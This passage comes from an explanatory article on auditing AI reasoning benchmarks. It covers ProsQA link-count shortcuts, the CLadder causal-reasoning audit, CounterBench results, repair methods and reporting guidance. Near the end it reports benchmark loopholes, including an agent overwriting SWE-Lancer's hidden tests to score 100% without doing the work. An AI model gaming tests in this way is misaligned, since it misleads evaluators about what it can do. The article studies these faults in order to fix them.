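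They then measured how often a model that had answered the original problem correctly also followed the change.

| GPT-2 model | Followed the change |
|---|---|
| Written steps | 72.5% |
| Coconut | 16.6% |
| CODI | 3.8% |
| Direct answers | 0.3% |

Coconut named one of the two candidates on all 405 edited problems, so its low score was not due to broken output. It gave the old answer on 331 of them. The low score was not a general effect of editing either. Jin and colleagues could also make an edit that preserved the answer on 345 problems, and on these Coconut scored 96.8% after the edits that preserved the answer and 20.9% after the edits that changed it.

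The number of incoming links may explain the preference for the old answer, gerpus. The edit reduces gerpus's incoming links from one to none and increases boompus's from two to three. If a model has learned that the right candidate usually has fewer incoming links, this change would strengthen its preference for gerpus. Jin and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but it would account for scores so far below 50%.

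Another possible explanation is that the model does follow links. Tom leads to boompus both before and after the edit. The generator never chooses a right candidate that the rival family also leads to, so a model could learn to trace the rival's links and reject any candidate they reach. That method takes several real steps of inference and works on the original problems, but it fails on the edited ones. The edited problems therefore test something slightly different from ordinary ProsQA. They are not too unfamiliar to solve, however, because the model with written steps, trained on the same problems, followed most of the changes.

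Jin and colleagues also found when Coconut stopped following most of the edits. Over the training stages that replaced two and then three written steps with internal ones, its accuracy on the original problems rose from 72.8% to 90.6%, while the share of edits it followed fell from 69.5% to 28.3%. Accuracy alone would not have revealed this fall. Most of it came in the first round of training with three internal steps, and it was largest on three-step problems, which no longer had any written steps. When the researchers postponed that stage, the fall came correspondingly later.

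In another experiment, they trained each internal step to predict the point that the missing written step would have reached. The share of edits the model followed at the end of training rose from 10% to 30%, and its accuracy on the original problems also rose. A model of this size can therefore score well while responding more to the links, although this one remained far behind the model that wrote out its steps.

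### A leak in the number of incoming links

*Not All Thinking Is Created Equal* (Cheng and Zhang, 2026) found the suspected shortcut in the data. ProsQA's generator tends to give the right candidate fewer incoming links than the wrong one. Among the points directly after the person in the question, the one that leads to the right candidate also tends to have fewer incoming and more outgoing links than the others.

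The procedure in the appendix doesn't explain the first clue, because it treats the two families alike. The clue may come from selecting problems by length. The 500 test problems need between three and six steps, although the procedure would also produce right candidates only one or two steps away. A point with many incoming links is more likely to have a short route to it, so a minimum length would favour right candidates with few incoming links. The minimum wouldn't affect the wrong candidate, which has no route from the person in the question. An auditor could check this by running the generator with and without the minimum. The shortcut baseline of always choosing the candidate with fewer incoming links can be computed without a model.

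To find out which models used the clues, Cheng and Zhang trained five small transformers from scratch on 400,000 problems of three to six steps:

- One answered directly.
- One wrote out its steps.
- One had six filler tokens before its answer.
- One had six internal steps and could still consult the question when it answered.
- One had six internal steps and had to answer from those steps alone.

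Neither model with internal steps learned from written solutions, whereas Coconut did. All the models were highly accurate on new problems of familiar length except the direct model, which did somewhat worse.

Cheng and Zhang then built matched pairs. They redirected one or two links outside the route, either to the right candidate or to the wrong one. This changed which candidate had fewer incoming links but not the route or the answer. The direct and filler-token models did much worse when the right candidate had more incoming links. The effect was much smaller in the two models with internal steps and smallest in the model that wrote out its steps.

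A second set of matched pairs reversed the clue at the start of the route. This time the model with written steps did worse, while the other four hardly changed. For its first step, it tended to choose the point with fewer incoming and more outgoing links, whether or not that point led to the answer. An auditor who had tried only the first set of pairs would have found no problem with this model. Reading its text would not have revealed the problem either, because a written first step doesn't show why the model chose it.

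These results show that the leak exists and that some models learn to depend on it. They don't show that Hao and colleagues' Coconut model did, because Cheng and Zhang's models had a different architecture and no pretraining, and only the one that wrote out its steps had written solutions to learn from.

### Routes of seven to twelve steps

Cheng and Zhang describe their rebuilt test, ProsQA-Ext, as controlled so that "no superficial features can be exploited", yet they later report clues it inherited from ProsQA. This apparent contradiction matters less for their long problems, because a different procedure generates those. That procedure builds two separate chains of equal length, then adds side branches and extra links. Each question is about the start of one chain, and the candidate answers are the ends of the two chains.

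In the long problems, the extra links lead only to points on the side branches, so each candidate has exactly one incoming link. Choosing the candidate with fewer links is therefore no better than guessing. The long problems are a fairer test than the shorter ones, even though the training problems still contain the leak.

On routes of seven to twelve steps, the model that had to answer from its internal steps alone did best, slightly ahead of the other model with internal steps. Both were clearly more accurate than the filler-token and direct models. The model with written steps did worst, despite its high accuracy on shorter routes.

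The model that wrote out its steps came last, but not necessarily because it relied on a shortcut. It had never written more than six steps in training, and these problems required up to twelve without a mistake. An auditor could check whether it tends to stop after six, or start it halfway along a route so that it has at most six left to write. The models with internal steps didn't have this problem because they used six steps for routes of every length.

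The long problems also allow an easier method than forward search. On each of the two chains, every point after the first has only one incoming link, so a model can start at either candidate and trace the chain back without choosing between branches. This is a valid way to find the answer, but a high score reached this way would not be evidence of a parallel search. The generator could prevent this by adding links into the chains from points that can't be reached from the person in the question.

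Cheng and Zhang have better evidence than accuracy for how their best model searches. They made pairs of problems in which swapping two links at a certain depth changed the answer. They then transplanted the internal state after a given step from one problem's run into the other's and let the model continue. In the model that answered from its internal steps alone, the transplant often changed the answer to match the problem it came from. Swaps near the start of the route took effect at early internal steps, and swaps further along took effect only at later ones, as expected if the model searches forward. The pattern was less clear in the other model with internal steps and absent in the filler-token model.

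These transplants provide stronger evidence than the probabilities Hao and colleagues read from Coconut, because changing the internal state changed the answer. Cheng and Zhang also looked for signs of backward tracing in the internal states and found no consistent ones. However, the model has only four layers, and its design forces it to depend on its internal steps. Its success is evidence that training can produce a hidden search, but it doesn't show that a pretrained model would develop one when it can also answer directly from the question.

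Coconut's ablations are therefore compatible with Cheng and Zhang's results. Running the pretrained Coconut on the first set of matched pairs, with and without its internal steps, would connect the two. If its accuracy drops sharply when the right candidate has more incoming links, the leak explains much of the original 97.0%. If its accuracy stays high whether or not the right candidate has more incoming links, a search within a single pass becomes the more likely explanation, and its failure on the edited problems needs another cause, such as rejecting whatever the rival family leads to.

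## Worked audit: the CLadder test of causal reasoning

CLadder, which Zhijing Jin and colleagues released in 2023, generates yes-or-no questions about cause and effect. Early models did little better than guessing, but the best current ones score above 90%. Clarke and colleagues argued in October 2026 that these models have probably learned patterns that the generator puts into its questions, and that their scores are not evidence of causal reasoning. Their audit makes a strong case that CLadder contains such patterns, but the evidence that frontier models depend on them is much weaker.

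### A question worked out

According to *RE-IMAGINE* (2025), each CLadder item has a causal graph, a query, a program that computes the answer, and a template that puts the graph and query into words. Every variable has two possible values. The queries belong to three levels, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl calls the ladder of causation. *CRAwDAD* (Vamosi and Forkert, 2025) illustrates them with coffee. The first level is about association, such as whether students who drink coffee get better test scores. The second is about intervention, such as whether scores would improve if someone made the students drink coffee. The third is about counterfactuals, such as whether Bob, who drank coffee and got 85%, would have done worse without it.

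Here is an invented second-level question of the same kind. The severity of an illness affects whether patients get a treatment, and both severity and treatment affect recovery. Half of all patients are severely ill. Doctors treat 80% of the severely ill and 20% of the mildly ill. The recovery rates are:

| | Untreated | Treated |
|---|---|---|
| Mildly ill | 80% | 90% |
| Severely ill | 30% | 40% |

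Will treatment increase the chance of recovery?

Four in five treated patients are severely ill, so 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 90% = 50% of treated patients recover. Only one in five untreated patients is severely ill, and 70% of untreated patients recover. The treatment looks harmful because doctors give it mostly to the sickest patients. Severity is a *confounder*, a common cause of the treatment and the outcome. The intended method removes its influence by working out how many patients would recover if everyone got the treatment:

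P(recovery | do(treated)) = Σ<sub>*s*</sub> P(*s*) × P(recovery | treated, *s*)

Here *s* stands for the two levels of severity, and "do" means that someone sets the treatment instead of observing who gets it. The result is 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 40% = 65%. The same sum for no treatment gives 55%, so the answer is yes.

### When comparing two numbers is correct

Clarke and colleagues began with the generator's code and output. Many questions about treatment effects give the probability of the outcome without the treatment, then with it, and ask either whether the treatment will increase the chance of that outcome or whether it will decrease it. A solver can answer nearly all of these questions by comparing the first two numbers and checking whether the question says "increase" or "decrease", even when it contains as many as seven probabilities. Almost the same rule works for the *effect of treatment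 on the treated*, which concerns only those who got the treatment.

For some questions this rule is the intended method, though Clarke and colleagues treat it as a shortcut. Suppose coffee affects alertness, alertness affects test scores, and the graph has no other arrows. If 40% of students without coffee and 55% of students with coffee get a high score, coffee raises the chance of a high score by 15 percentage points, because there is nothing to adjust for.

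*Towards a Universal Causal Reasoner* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a general way to recognise such cases. The method deletes every arrow that leaves the treatment. If no remaining path carries an association between the treatment and the outcome, comparing the two probabilities is correct. After this deletion, nothing connects coffee to scores in the coffee graph, but severity still connects treatment to recovery in the illness graph. Dai and colleagues also found that, before filtering, 57.9% of the intervention and counterfactual questions from their own question generator could be answered with a simpler calculation from a lower level of the ladder. CLadder's share may differ, but an auditor can compute it from the graphs.

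In questions with a confounder, the rule works for another reason. Suppose the first two numbers in the illness question are the recovery rates of the mildly ill, 80% and 90%. Comparing them gives the right answer because the treatment also helps the severely ill. It would fail if the treatment harmed the severely ill enough to outweigh the benefit to the mildly ill. Clarke and colleagues report that the generator's easy setting gives causal links consistent directions across all 37 of its ordinary stories, which probably makes such reversals rare. A model can therefore ignore the confounder and still be right, which is a real leak.

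A fair test of whether a model adjusts for confounders therefore needs questions in which relying on the first two numbers gives the wrong answer. CLadder can't contain many of these, because a simple classifier given the two numbers got 96.8% of 1,200 treatment-effect questions right.

A high score on these questions is also poor evidence that a model has seen CLadder before. Clarke and colleagues chose OLMo-3.1-32B, an open model, because it was unlikely to have seen the benchmark. It scored 97.3% on these questions without any training on CLadder.

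### What a random forest can and cannot predict

To measure how well surface features predict the answers, Clarke and colleagues ran the generator again and collected 9,866 new questions of ten types. They trained a random forest on features such as each question's length, its first, second and last probabilities, the relative sizes and products of those probabilities, and the presence of strings like "increase" and "not". It answered 86.8% of the questions correctly in ten-fold cross-validation. Pacchiardi and colleagues had found CLadder among the less predictable tests, but they used word-count classifiers, which could not compare two numbers well.

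Some of the forest's features are close to the intended method, since products of probabilities occur in the correct formulas and some questions require only comparing two probabilities. The 87% therefore reflects both shortcuts and rough versions of the right calculation. It also averages over question types on which the forest scored very differently. The table gives the scores in percent.

| Question type | Random forest | OLMo-3.1-32B | GPT-5.6-Sol | GPT-5.6-Sol with reasoning |
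|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average treatment effect | 96.8 | 97.3 | 97.4 | 99.1 |
| Effect on the treated | 99.0 | 47.5 | 84.1 | 88.3 |
| Marginal probability | 93.8 | 54.5 | 90.2 | 98.8 |
| Correlation | 90.4 | 53.2 | 65.6 | 93.2 |
| Explaining away | 92.2 | 70.1 | 97.3 | 98.3 |
| Direct effect | 81.2 | 70.7 | 82.2 | 91.1 |
| Indirect effect | 81.5 | 60.2 | 87.2 | 93.5 |
| Collider bias | 100.0 | 50.0 | 73.1 | 69.7 |
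| Backdoor adjustment | 62.2 | 51.4 | 94.6 | 92.4 |
| Deterministic counterfactual | 48.6 | 63.2 | 72.2 | 93.4 |
| All | 86.8 | 63.9 | 84.4 | 93.5 |

The collider questions have the simplest answer pattern. A *collider* is a common effect of two causes. Vamosi and Forkert print an example in which talent and effort both help students get into elite institutions. Among those admitted, the two have a correlation of −0.66, because a student with less of one usually needed more of the other. The correct answer is that talent does not affect effort, and the correlation is included to mislead. Clarke and colleagues found that the answer key depends only on the wording. The answer is always "no" to "does X affect Y" and always "yes" to "does X not affect Y".

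Each of these answers is correct, but together they let a model score 100% by looking for the word "not". If frontier models' scores came from patterns in the generator's output, the models should have learned this one. Yet GPT-5.6-Sol scored 69.7% on collider questions with reasoning, and the older GPT-5.2 scored 58.6%, so neither was using the most reliable pattern in the test. GPT-5.5 scored 94.5%, which it could have reached by causal reasoning or by using the pattern.

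The results on deterministic counterfactuals are also hard to reconcile with the audit's conclusion. The forest did no better than guessing on these questions, while GPT-5.6-Sol got 93.4% right with reasoning. Some other shortcut may exist, but the audit's features don't account for that score.

### Exposure and growing ability

Clarke and colleagues next asked whether language models could learn the patterns from CLadder's published questions. They tested OLMo-3.1-32B and three smaller open models, which scored between 52.1% and 63.9% on the new questions before training. Every model scored above 80% after training on 2,000 published questions with their answers, and above 94% after training on 16,000.

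This shows that exposure could produce scores like those of the frontier models, but not what the trained models learned. Clarke and colleagues found that models of very different sizes improved at about the same rate, which they consider a sign of superficial learning. But a model could also learn the correct formulas, at least approximately, from thousands of examples. Testing the trained models on confounded questions where the two-number rule fails would help distinguish between these explanations.

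It is plausible that models saw CLadder during training. More than 20 other evaluations have used its data, and many public repositories hold copies. Clarke and colleagues also cite a report that OpenAI's o4-mini produced text in CLadder's style without being asked to. Their main evidence that exposure affected scores is a graph in which accuracy rises with model release date. Newer models have had more chances to see CLadder, but they are also better at arithmetic, logic and following instructions, so either could explain the rise. Clarke and colleagues acknowledge that models also became larger and more complex over this period.

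Comparing the same model with and without reasoning is more informative because it holds training exposure constant. Turning on reasoning raised GPT-5.2's score from 76.3% to 91.7%, GPT-5.5's from 81.4% to 94.7%, and GPT-5.6-Sol's from 84.4% to 93.5%. On correlation questions, GPT-5.6-Sol gained almost 28 points. Extra reasoning would help a great deal if a model had to combine several probabilities, but little if it only compared two numbers or looked for a word. The gains therefore fit calculation better, though they don't prove it, because reasoning might also help a model apply a pattern it had learned.

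Models with little or no exposure to CLadder also did better elsewhere than in the audit. Dai and colleagues tested the two OLMo models on published CLadder questions before giving them any causal training. OLMo-3-7B scored 74.2% and OLMo-3.1-32B scored 78.0%, compared with 55.3% and 63.9% in the audit. The questions are unlikely to explain the gap, because Clarke and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 did about equally well on the published questions and the new ones. The models probably had more room to write out their reasoning in Dai and colleagues' test. If so, a model that has probably never seen CLadder can get more than three quarters of it right, which leaves less of a high score to be explained by exposure.

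### Deleting the graph

Clarke and colleagues then tested five frontier models without the background, without the description of the causal graph, and without either. Formal causal reasoning requires this text, but the models' accuracy fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Clarke and colleagues conclude that the models largely ignore this information.

Formally, the illness question can't be answered without the graph. If we reverse one arrow, so that the treatment affects severity rather than severity affecting the treatment, the percentages can all stay the same. But severity is now part of how the treatment works, so adjusting for it would be a mistake. The correct comparison is between recovery rates of 50% with treatment and 70% without it, which changes the answer from yes to no.

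However, a competent reader can often guess the graph. Anyone who reads about severe illness, treatment and recovery will assume that doctors respond to severity. The stated probabilities also give clues, since a question usually lists recovery rates by severity only when severity matters to the answer. In a question like the one about coffee, most readers would assume that nothing confounds the result and compare the two numbers, and so would a model that reasons causally but has to answer yes or no.

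The small drop is therefore weak evidence about how the models answer complete questions. A better experiment would use only questions that have nonsense words and for which two plausible graphs give opposite answers. Removing the graph from these questions should lower accuracy to about 50%, and restoring it should bring accuracy back to its former level. A score of about 50% both with and without the graph would be good evidence that a model can't use the graph.

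### The right chance level

Clarke and colleagues also tried three harsher deletions, removing only the first probability in each question, only the second, or all of them. They expected accuracy to fall to 50%, because the questions no longer contained enough information to calculate the answer. The models still scored 11 to 21 points above that.

50% is too low a prediction, partly because the remaining probability is informative about the missing one. If 90% of coffee drinkers get a high score, the figure for other students is probably lower. When both probabilities are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, someone who sees only one and guesses sensibly whether the other is higher will be right 75% of the time. CLadder's probabilities don't follow exactly that distribution, but the correct prediction for a two-number question is clearly above 50%.

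Some questions also keep all the information needed to answer them. Collider questions depend on the graph and the wording, backdoor-adjustment questions ask which method to use, and deterministic counterfactuals state rules instead of probabilities. These three types make up 1,466 of the 9,866 questions, or about 15%. A model that got 90% of them right and guessed on the rest would score 56%.

Graphs can settle other questions without the probabilities. If two variables are connected only through a common effect, neither affects the other. Clarke and colleagues list this among the patterns that make CLadder's answers predictable, but a causal reasoner should notice that no causal path exists. Knowledge of the world may also help models answer, because the new questions are about ordinary things such as talent and hard work.

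An auditor can replace the 50% with a partial-input baseline, measured by retraining the random forest on the shortened questions and reporting its accuracy for each type. If the forest and the language models both score about 65%, the text left in the shortened questions explains the models' result. Even a higher score would not show that the models guess when given the complete question.

### Deleting a single word

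Clarke and colleagues also looked for the words that most affected GPT-5.2's answers. They took marginal questions, which ask about the overall probability of an outcome, removed one token at a time, and ran every version 100 times. The model always answered one question correctly, but was almost always wrong when they removed "hard" from "hard-working". On a nearly identical question it was right only 8% of the time, and removing any of several tokens raised its accuracy to almost 100%.

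A model could produce these swings without using a shortcut. Suppose 48% of students are hard-working, and 62% of those students and 41% of the others get into an elite institution. The overall admission rate is 0.48 × 62% + 0.52 × 41%, or about 51%, so admission is slightly more likely than rejection. A model that estimates this sum without writing it out could easily get a figure below 50%, and any small change to the text might move its estimate from one side of 50% to the other. Repeating the question 100 times would then give nearly the same answer every time, so a swing from 100% to 0% may reflect a small change in a single estimate.

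The results seem to come from GPT-5.2 without reasoning, which got 74.9% of the marginal questions right. With reasoning it got 99.1%, so it would rarely have failed the same question 92 times out of 100. The word "hard" also affects the question's meaning, because removing it from one mention of "hard-working" leaves two different descriptions of the same students.

The experiment is good evidence that GPT-5.2's immediate answers are unreliable. To find out why, an auditor could plot the size of each swing against how far the correct probability is from 50%. Large swings far from 50% would support the idea that particular words trigger particular answers, while swings only near 50% would suggest imprecise arithmetic.

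### The CounterBench result

If models had learned CLadder's patterns instead of causal reasoning, they should do badly on an independent test. Clarke and colleagues used CounterBench, which Chen, Singh and colleagues (2025) built to test counterfactual reasoning with formal rules and nonsense names. Its answers are split evenly between yes and no. People scored 97.75%, so its answer key must match how careful readers understand nearly all the questions.

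A made-up question of this type might state that zorp causes blim and blim causes tarn, then ask whether tarn would occur if zorp had not. If the rules list every cause, the answer is no. But in ordinary English, "causes" doesn't rule out other causes, so tarn might still occur. Dai and colleagues class the wording of both CounterBench and CLadder as ambiguous.

The audit tested nine commercial model configurations and four open models on CounterBench, and all 13 scored between 48.6% and 52.2%. Other researchers got very different results from weaker models. *FLEx* (Avsian, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) asked models to write out their reasoning first.

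| Model | CounterBench score (%) | Tested by |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 82.8 | Avsian and colleagues |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.0 | Avsian and colleagues |
| Qwen3-32B | 69.9 | Dai and colleagues |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 68.3 | Dai and colleagues |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 50.4 | Clarke and colleagues |
| GPT-5.6-Sol with reasoning | 52.1 | Clarke and colleagues |

The prompt probably explains part of the difference. Clarke and colleagues asked the commercial models for one-word answers. Chen and colleagues had found that most models scored near 50% with plain prompts, but that prompts leading a model through the problem step by step raised the best score to 91.8%. The lack of such steps could explain the results of models that answer immediately.

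It doesn't explain the results of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6-Sol with reasoning enabled, because these models can work through a problem before giving their one-word answer. Both got about 94% of CLadder's deterministic counterfactuals right, and Clarke and colleagues describe CLadder and CounterBench as very similar in design and phrasing. A model with that score is unlikely to have no ability on CounterBench, given that Qwen-2.5-72B, a model from 2024, gets more than four fifths of it right.

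The scores are also suspiciously alike. If 13 people answered 1,200 questions by flipping coins, their scores would have a standard deviation of about 1.4 percentage points. The audit's 13 scores have a standard deviation of about 1.2, although the models range from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-5.6-Sol with reasoning. The models may have given the same answer nearly every time, the prompt may have left out the rules, or the scoring program may have misread the replies. The answer key was probably not scrambled, because the four open models scored between 59.2% and 71.5% after training on 4,000 CLadder questions. An auditor should count the yes and no answers, read a sample of complete replies, and rerun OLMo-3.1-32B with room to reason. Until someone does this, the result is poor evidence about what frontier models can do.

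The random forest's 79.1% on CounterBench is just as odd. Clarke and colleagues write that the forest "transfers" to CounterBench, which implies that they trained it on CLadder. But it scored only 48.6% on CLadder's deterministic counterfactuals, which appear to be the CLadder questions most similar to CounterBench's. If they trained it on CounterBench instead, nothing was transferred. Either way, surface features predict nearly four fifths of CounterBench's answers, so a high score on it would need a separate audit.

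Even if the CounterBench scores are accurate, they don't support the audit's preferred explanation. The forest and the open models trained on CLadder, which Clarke and colleagues cite as examples of pattern learning, all scored well above 50% on CounterBench. If frontier models had learned the same patterns, they should have too. Clarke and colleagues accept that the frontier models don't seem to rely on the same combination of features. Neither those patterns nor causal reasoning would explain a score of 50%, which is another reason to suspect a problem with the prompt or the scoring.

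### Evidence from formal mathematics

By late 2026, AI systems could do mathematics far harder than anything in CLadder. Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (September 2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow, with a computer-checked proof. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (December 2026) reported that another OpenAI model had disproved a major conjecture in topology and that its main result was proved in Lean, a language for checking proofs. A proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows, so a model can't pass by guessing which answer is more common.

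These results come from different systems than the ones in the audit, and those systems used far more computing time. The results still make it likely that frontier models with reasoning can read a graph with a few variables, choose a formula and multiply some percentages, which is what CLadder requires. But a model that can do this may still take a shortcut when one is available, so its success in mathematics doesn't show how it answers CLadder questions. That success mainly weakens the argument that exposure must explain the high scores because reasoning could not.

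### What stays true if the models can reason

Several of the audit's findings concern the questions themselves, so they hold regardless of what models can do. A total score of 87% or less is not evidence of causal reasoning, because a random forest can reach it. Scores on treatment effects give little information about confounders as long as the two-number rule nearly always works. Deleting the graph lowers the total so little that the total doesn't measure whether a model uses the graph, even if the model would use it when necessary. Keeping the generator secret would stop models from learning its patterns but wouldn't fix these three faults.

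Dai and colleagues examined 50 CLadder questions by hand and found problems in 8, such as missing information, ambiguous wording or a wrong answer in the key. The sample is small, so the true rate could be from about 8% to 29%. Faulty questions might explain why GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, all with reasoning, scored between 88.3% and 88.6% on questions about the effect of treatment on the treated. The random forest scored 99.0% on the same questions, perhaps because it had learned the key's mistakes.

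Questions with wrong answers in the key would test for exposure better than release dates do. Experts could find these questions by solving a sample without seeing the key, then comparing their answers with it. On these questions, a model that reasons should match the experts' answers, while one that has learned from the generator's output should tend to match the key.

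## Repairing the test and reporting the score

The faults the CLadder audit established are in the questions, so they will remain until someone changes the test. Each of the usual repairs removes one kind of fault but has a drawback, and several can introduce a new kind.

### Repairs and their side effects

Deleting surplus problems can balance a shortcut feature, but it can require generating dozens of times as many problems as the test needs. Choosing the question after the facts and rules also balances the feature and adds almost no work. Both methods leave clues outside the balanced features.

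A generator can instead build instances in *mirrored pairs*, which share a feature but have opposite answers. For example, changing "Max is a wug" to "Max is a zun" reverses the answer without changing any rule. A solver that uses only features of the rules and the candidates, in any combination, gives the same answer to both instances, so it scores exactly 50%.

Any difference between the two versions can still reveal the answer. Here the chain to "blick" has three steps and the chain to "kiv" has one. If every pair followed this pattern, a model could check a single step, pick the more frequent word when that failed, and score 100%. The generator must therefore give both versions chains of the same length. The two versions are also not independent, so 1,000 instances count as only 500 pairs.

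Another repair is to filter out the problems that a simple model solves, but this can make a clue stronger. Suppose the correct candidate is the more frequent one in 900 of 1,000 problems and the less frequent one in the other 100. If the evaluator removes the 900 that counting solves, always choosing the less frequent candidate scores 100% on the rest. The evaluator should keep enough of the solved problems that choosing the more frequent candidate is right half the time.

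Filtering out problems that a simple model gets right also raises the share of problems with a wrong answer in the key. Suppose the key is wrong for 20 of 1,000 two-choice problems, and the model picks the truly correct answer 90% of the time. The filter removes 882 of the 980 sound problems but only 2 of the 20 faulty ones, because the model's correct answers to the other 18 don't match the key. Faulty problems then make up 18 of the remaining 116, or 16%, compared with 2% before.

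Filtering with strong models carries the same risk. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) built a test of questions that people find easy, keeping only those that at least one of several leading models got wrong. They then dropped 115 of 251 groups of questions because of ambiguity, wrong answers, grading problems or variants that changed the task. Some of these faults would have existed without the filter, but people need to check a filtered test thoroughly.

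Open answers remove the clues in the options and most lucky guesses, but they are harder to score. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes several scoring errors. A program that searches a reply for the right answer also gives credit to a model that lists every possible answer. In τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, some requests were deliberately impossible, and an agent passed them if it left the database unchanged. An agent that did nothing therefore scored 38% on the airline tasks, while one based on GPT-4o scored 35%. Generated tests can often avoid such errors by asking for something a program can verify completely, such as every link of a route through a graph.

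But making answers verifiable can narrow the test. Ma and colleagues accept only puzzle rules that a program can run backward to check each puzzle. This excludes rules as simple as sorting a list, because many lists have the same sorted version. The check also doesn't establish that the examples in a puzzle point to only one rule, which a solver needs to find the intended answer.

Withholding the generator keeps its output out of training data. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has launched a programme that tests models on data they have not seen, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. But outsiders can't audit a secret test, and secrecy doesn't remove any leak the test contains. Kelly and colleagues compromise by publishing 112 of their 544 questions. The public questions rank models almost exactly as the full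 set does, so they are useful to other researchers, but they are also a good guide for developers who want to generate similar training data.

Replacing a public version of the test breaks the comparison with older scores. If a model scored 90% on the old version and 80% on the new one, the new problems may be harder, or the model may have already seen the old ones. Educational testers link two versions through *anchor items*, which appear in both. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) recommends doing this whenever the AI model changes in a test of people who work with AI. The anchor items have to stay private from the start. If models have trained on them, they will do better on those items than on the new problems, which will then look harder than they are.

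### Scoring by consistency

An evaluator can also keep the problems and change the scoring. A *consistency score* counts an item only if the model answers all its variants correctly. Suppose each item has four variants and a model gets 95% of the individual answers right. If its errors are independent, its consistency score will be about 81% (0.95<sup>4</sup>). If it gets every variant wrong on 5% of the items and every variant right on the rest, its consistency score will be 95%.

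For accuracy *a* and *k* variants, the consistency score must lie between

max(0, 1 − *k*(1 − *a*)) and *a*

which here is between 80% and 95%. It falls to 80% when no item contains more than one wrong answer. Among models with the same accuracy, a lower consistency score means that the errors are spread over more items. It is not evidence of a shortcut, since a model that reasons well but slips on one answer in 20 scores 81%.

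A consistency score can reveal a shortcut only if the variants of a question reverse the feature the model is suspected of using. If the four variants differ only in their nouns, a model that counts words gets all four right or all four wrong. On a test where counting works 90% of the time, its accuracy and consistency score are both 90%. With mirrored pairs, the same model gets one answer right in each pair, so its accuracy is 50% and its consistency score is zero.

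Consistency scoring, which requires correct answers to every variant of a problem, also lowers the score expected from guessing. Someone who guesses on two-choice problems gets both variants in a pair right 25% of the time, and all four in a set of four right about 6% of the time. A consistency score of 40% may therefore be well above chance.

### Humanity's First Exam

Kelly and colleagues use a strict form of consistency scoring. Their test has 136 families of four questions, each made up of an original and three variants with changes such as different names, clause order or layout. Over half the families include images. The researchers ran 18 models six times on each question. Their main measure is the probability that four runs drawn from the six are all correct, for all four questions, which requires 16 correct answers. If a model answers a question correctly *c* times out of six, that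 question contributes

C(*c*, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(*n*, 4) is the number of ways to choose four runs from *n*. Five correct runs give 5/15, so a single wrong answer among a family's 24 lowers its score from 100% to 33%.

The table gives the results for four models, in percent. The last two columns are calculated from the first two, for comparison with the actual score.

| Model | One run right | Four runs of one question right | All 16 right | Expected if all runs were independent | Expected if only the questions were independent |
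|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8 | 97.5 | 92.4 | 70.1 | 90.4 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6 | 93.8 | 80.5 | 48.7 | 77.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4 | 91.5 | 73.7 | 33.5 | 70.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2 | 87.8 | 63.0 | 22.9 | 59.4 |

The actual scores are far higher than they would be if runs were independent, because a model that fails a question once tends to fail it again. They are only slightly higher than they would be if questions were independent, so failing one question is weak evidence that a model will fail variants of it. Kelly and colleagues infer that lack of ability is rarely the reason models fail.

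This inference assumes that the variants are equally hard. On average they were about as hard as the originals, but in many families different models failed the same question. In one spatial family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, with 78 failures in 108 runs. The other three questions had 11 failures combined. That variant may be harder in a way its writers didn't intend. People attempted only the original questions, so the human results can't show whether it is.

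The human results also make the low consistency scores less surprising. People were right 90.8% of the time on the originals kept in the final test, which is below the single-run accuracy of all four models in the table. If their errors were independent, people would get all four of four such questions right only 68% of the time, with one attempt at each. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that they have no consistency score for people.

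The scores need to be broken down further to serve as evidence about reasoning. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and GPT-6.2 Astra's consistency score on mathematical and algorithmic questions was 98.3%. Refusals also lower the score. Claude Opus 5.5 refused in 1.6% of runs, and counting those refusals as correct would raise its score from 63.0% to about 67%. Kelly and colleagues treat refusals as failures, which makes sense for a measure of reliability, but a report about a skill should list them separately.

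### What reviews and official guidance ask for

Most published benchmarks give less information than this. Of the 445 that Bean and colleagues reviewed, only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Most (78.2%) defined what they measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. The review makes eight recommendations:

1. Define the skill.
2. Measure only that skill.
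3. Choose problems that represent the whole task.
4. Disclose the limits of reused data.
5. Prepare for contamination.
6. Use statistics to compare models.
7. Analyse the errors.
8. Justify the claim to validity.

Bean and colleagues apply these to GSM8K and find it generally valid as a measure of school mathematics. They ask for more clarity when people interpret its scores as evidence of logical reasoning.

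Zhu and colleagues wrote the Agentic Benchmark Checklist for tests in which an AI agent uses tools to carry out a task. It covers whether only an agent with the target skill can solve the task, whether a passing result means that the agent solved it, and whether the benchmark's developers report its weaknesses. Of ten popular benchmarks, seven had faults in their tasks, seven had faults in their scoring, and all ten had gaps in their reporting.

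Some of the faults inflated agents' scores. In SWE-Lancer, a programming test, an agent could overwrite the hidden tests and score 100% without doing any work. Other faults lowered scores, as in OSWorld, where changes to real websites broke 13 of the 46 browser tasks that Zhu and colleagues examined, and one agent's score came out 28 points too low.

Official guidance has begun to address the same issues. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the European Union and Japan, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* in 2026. The document recommends that evaluators define precisely what they are measuring before they run a test, explain why the test measures it, report uncertainty, and look for loopholes that let a model score without solving the task. Evaluators who adjust their prompts should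 do so on different problems from those used for the final score. The document does not cover how to interpret results.

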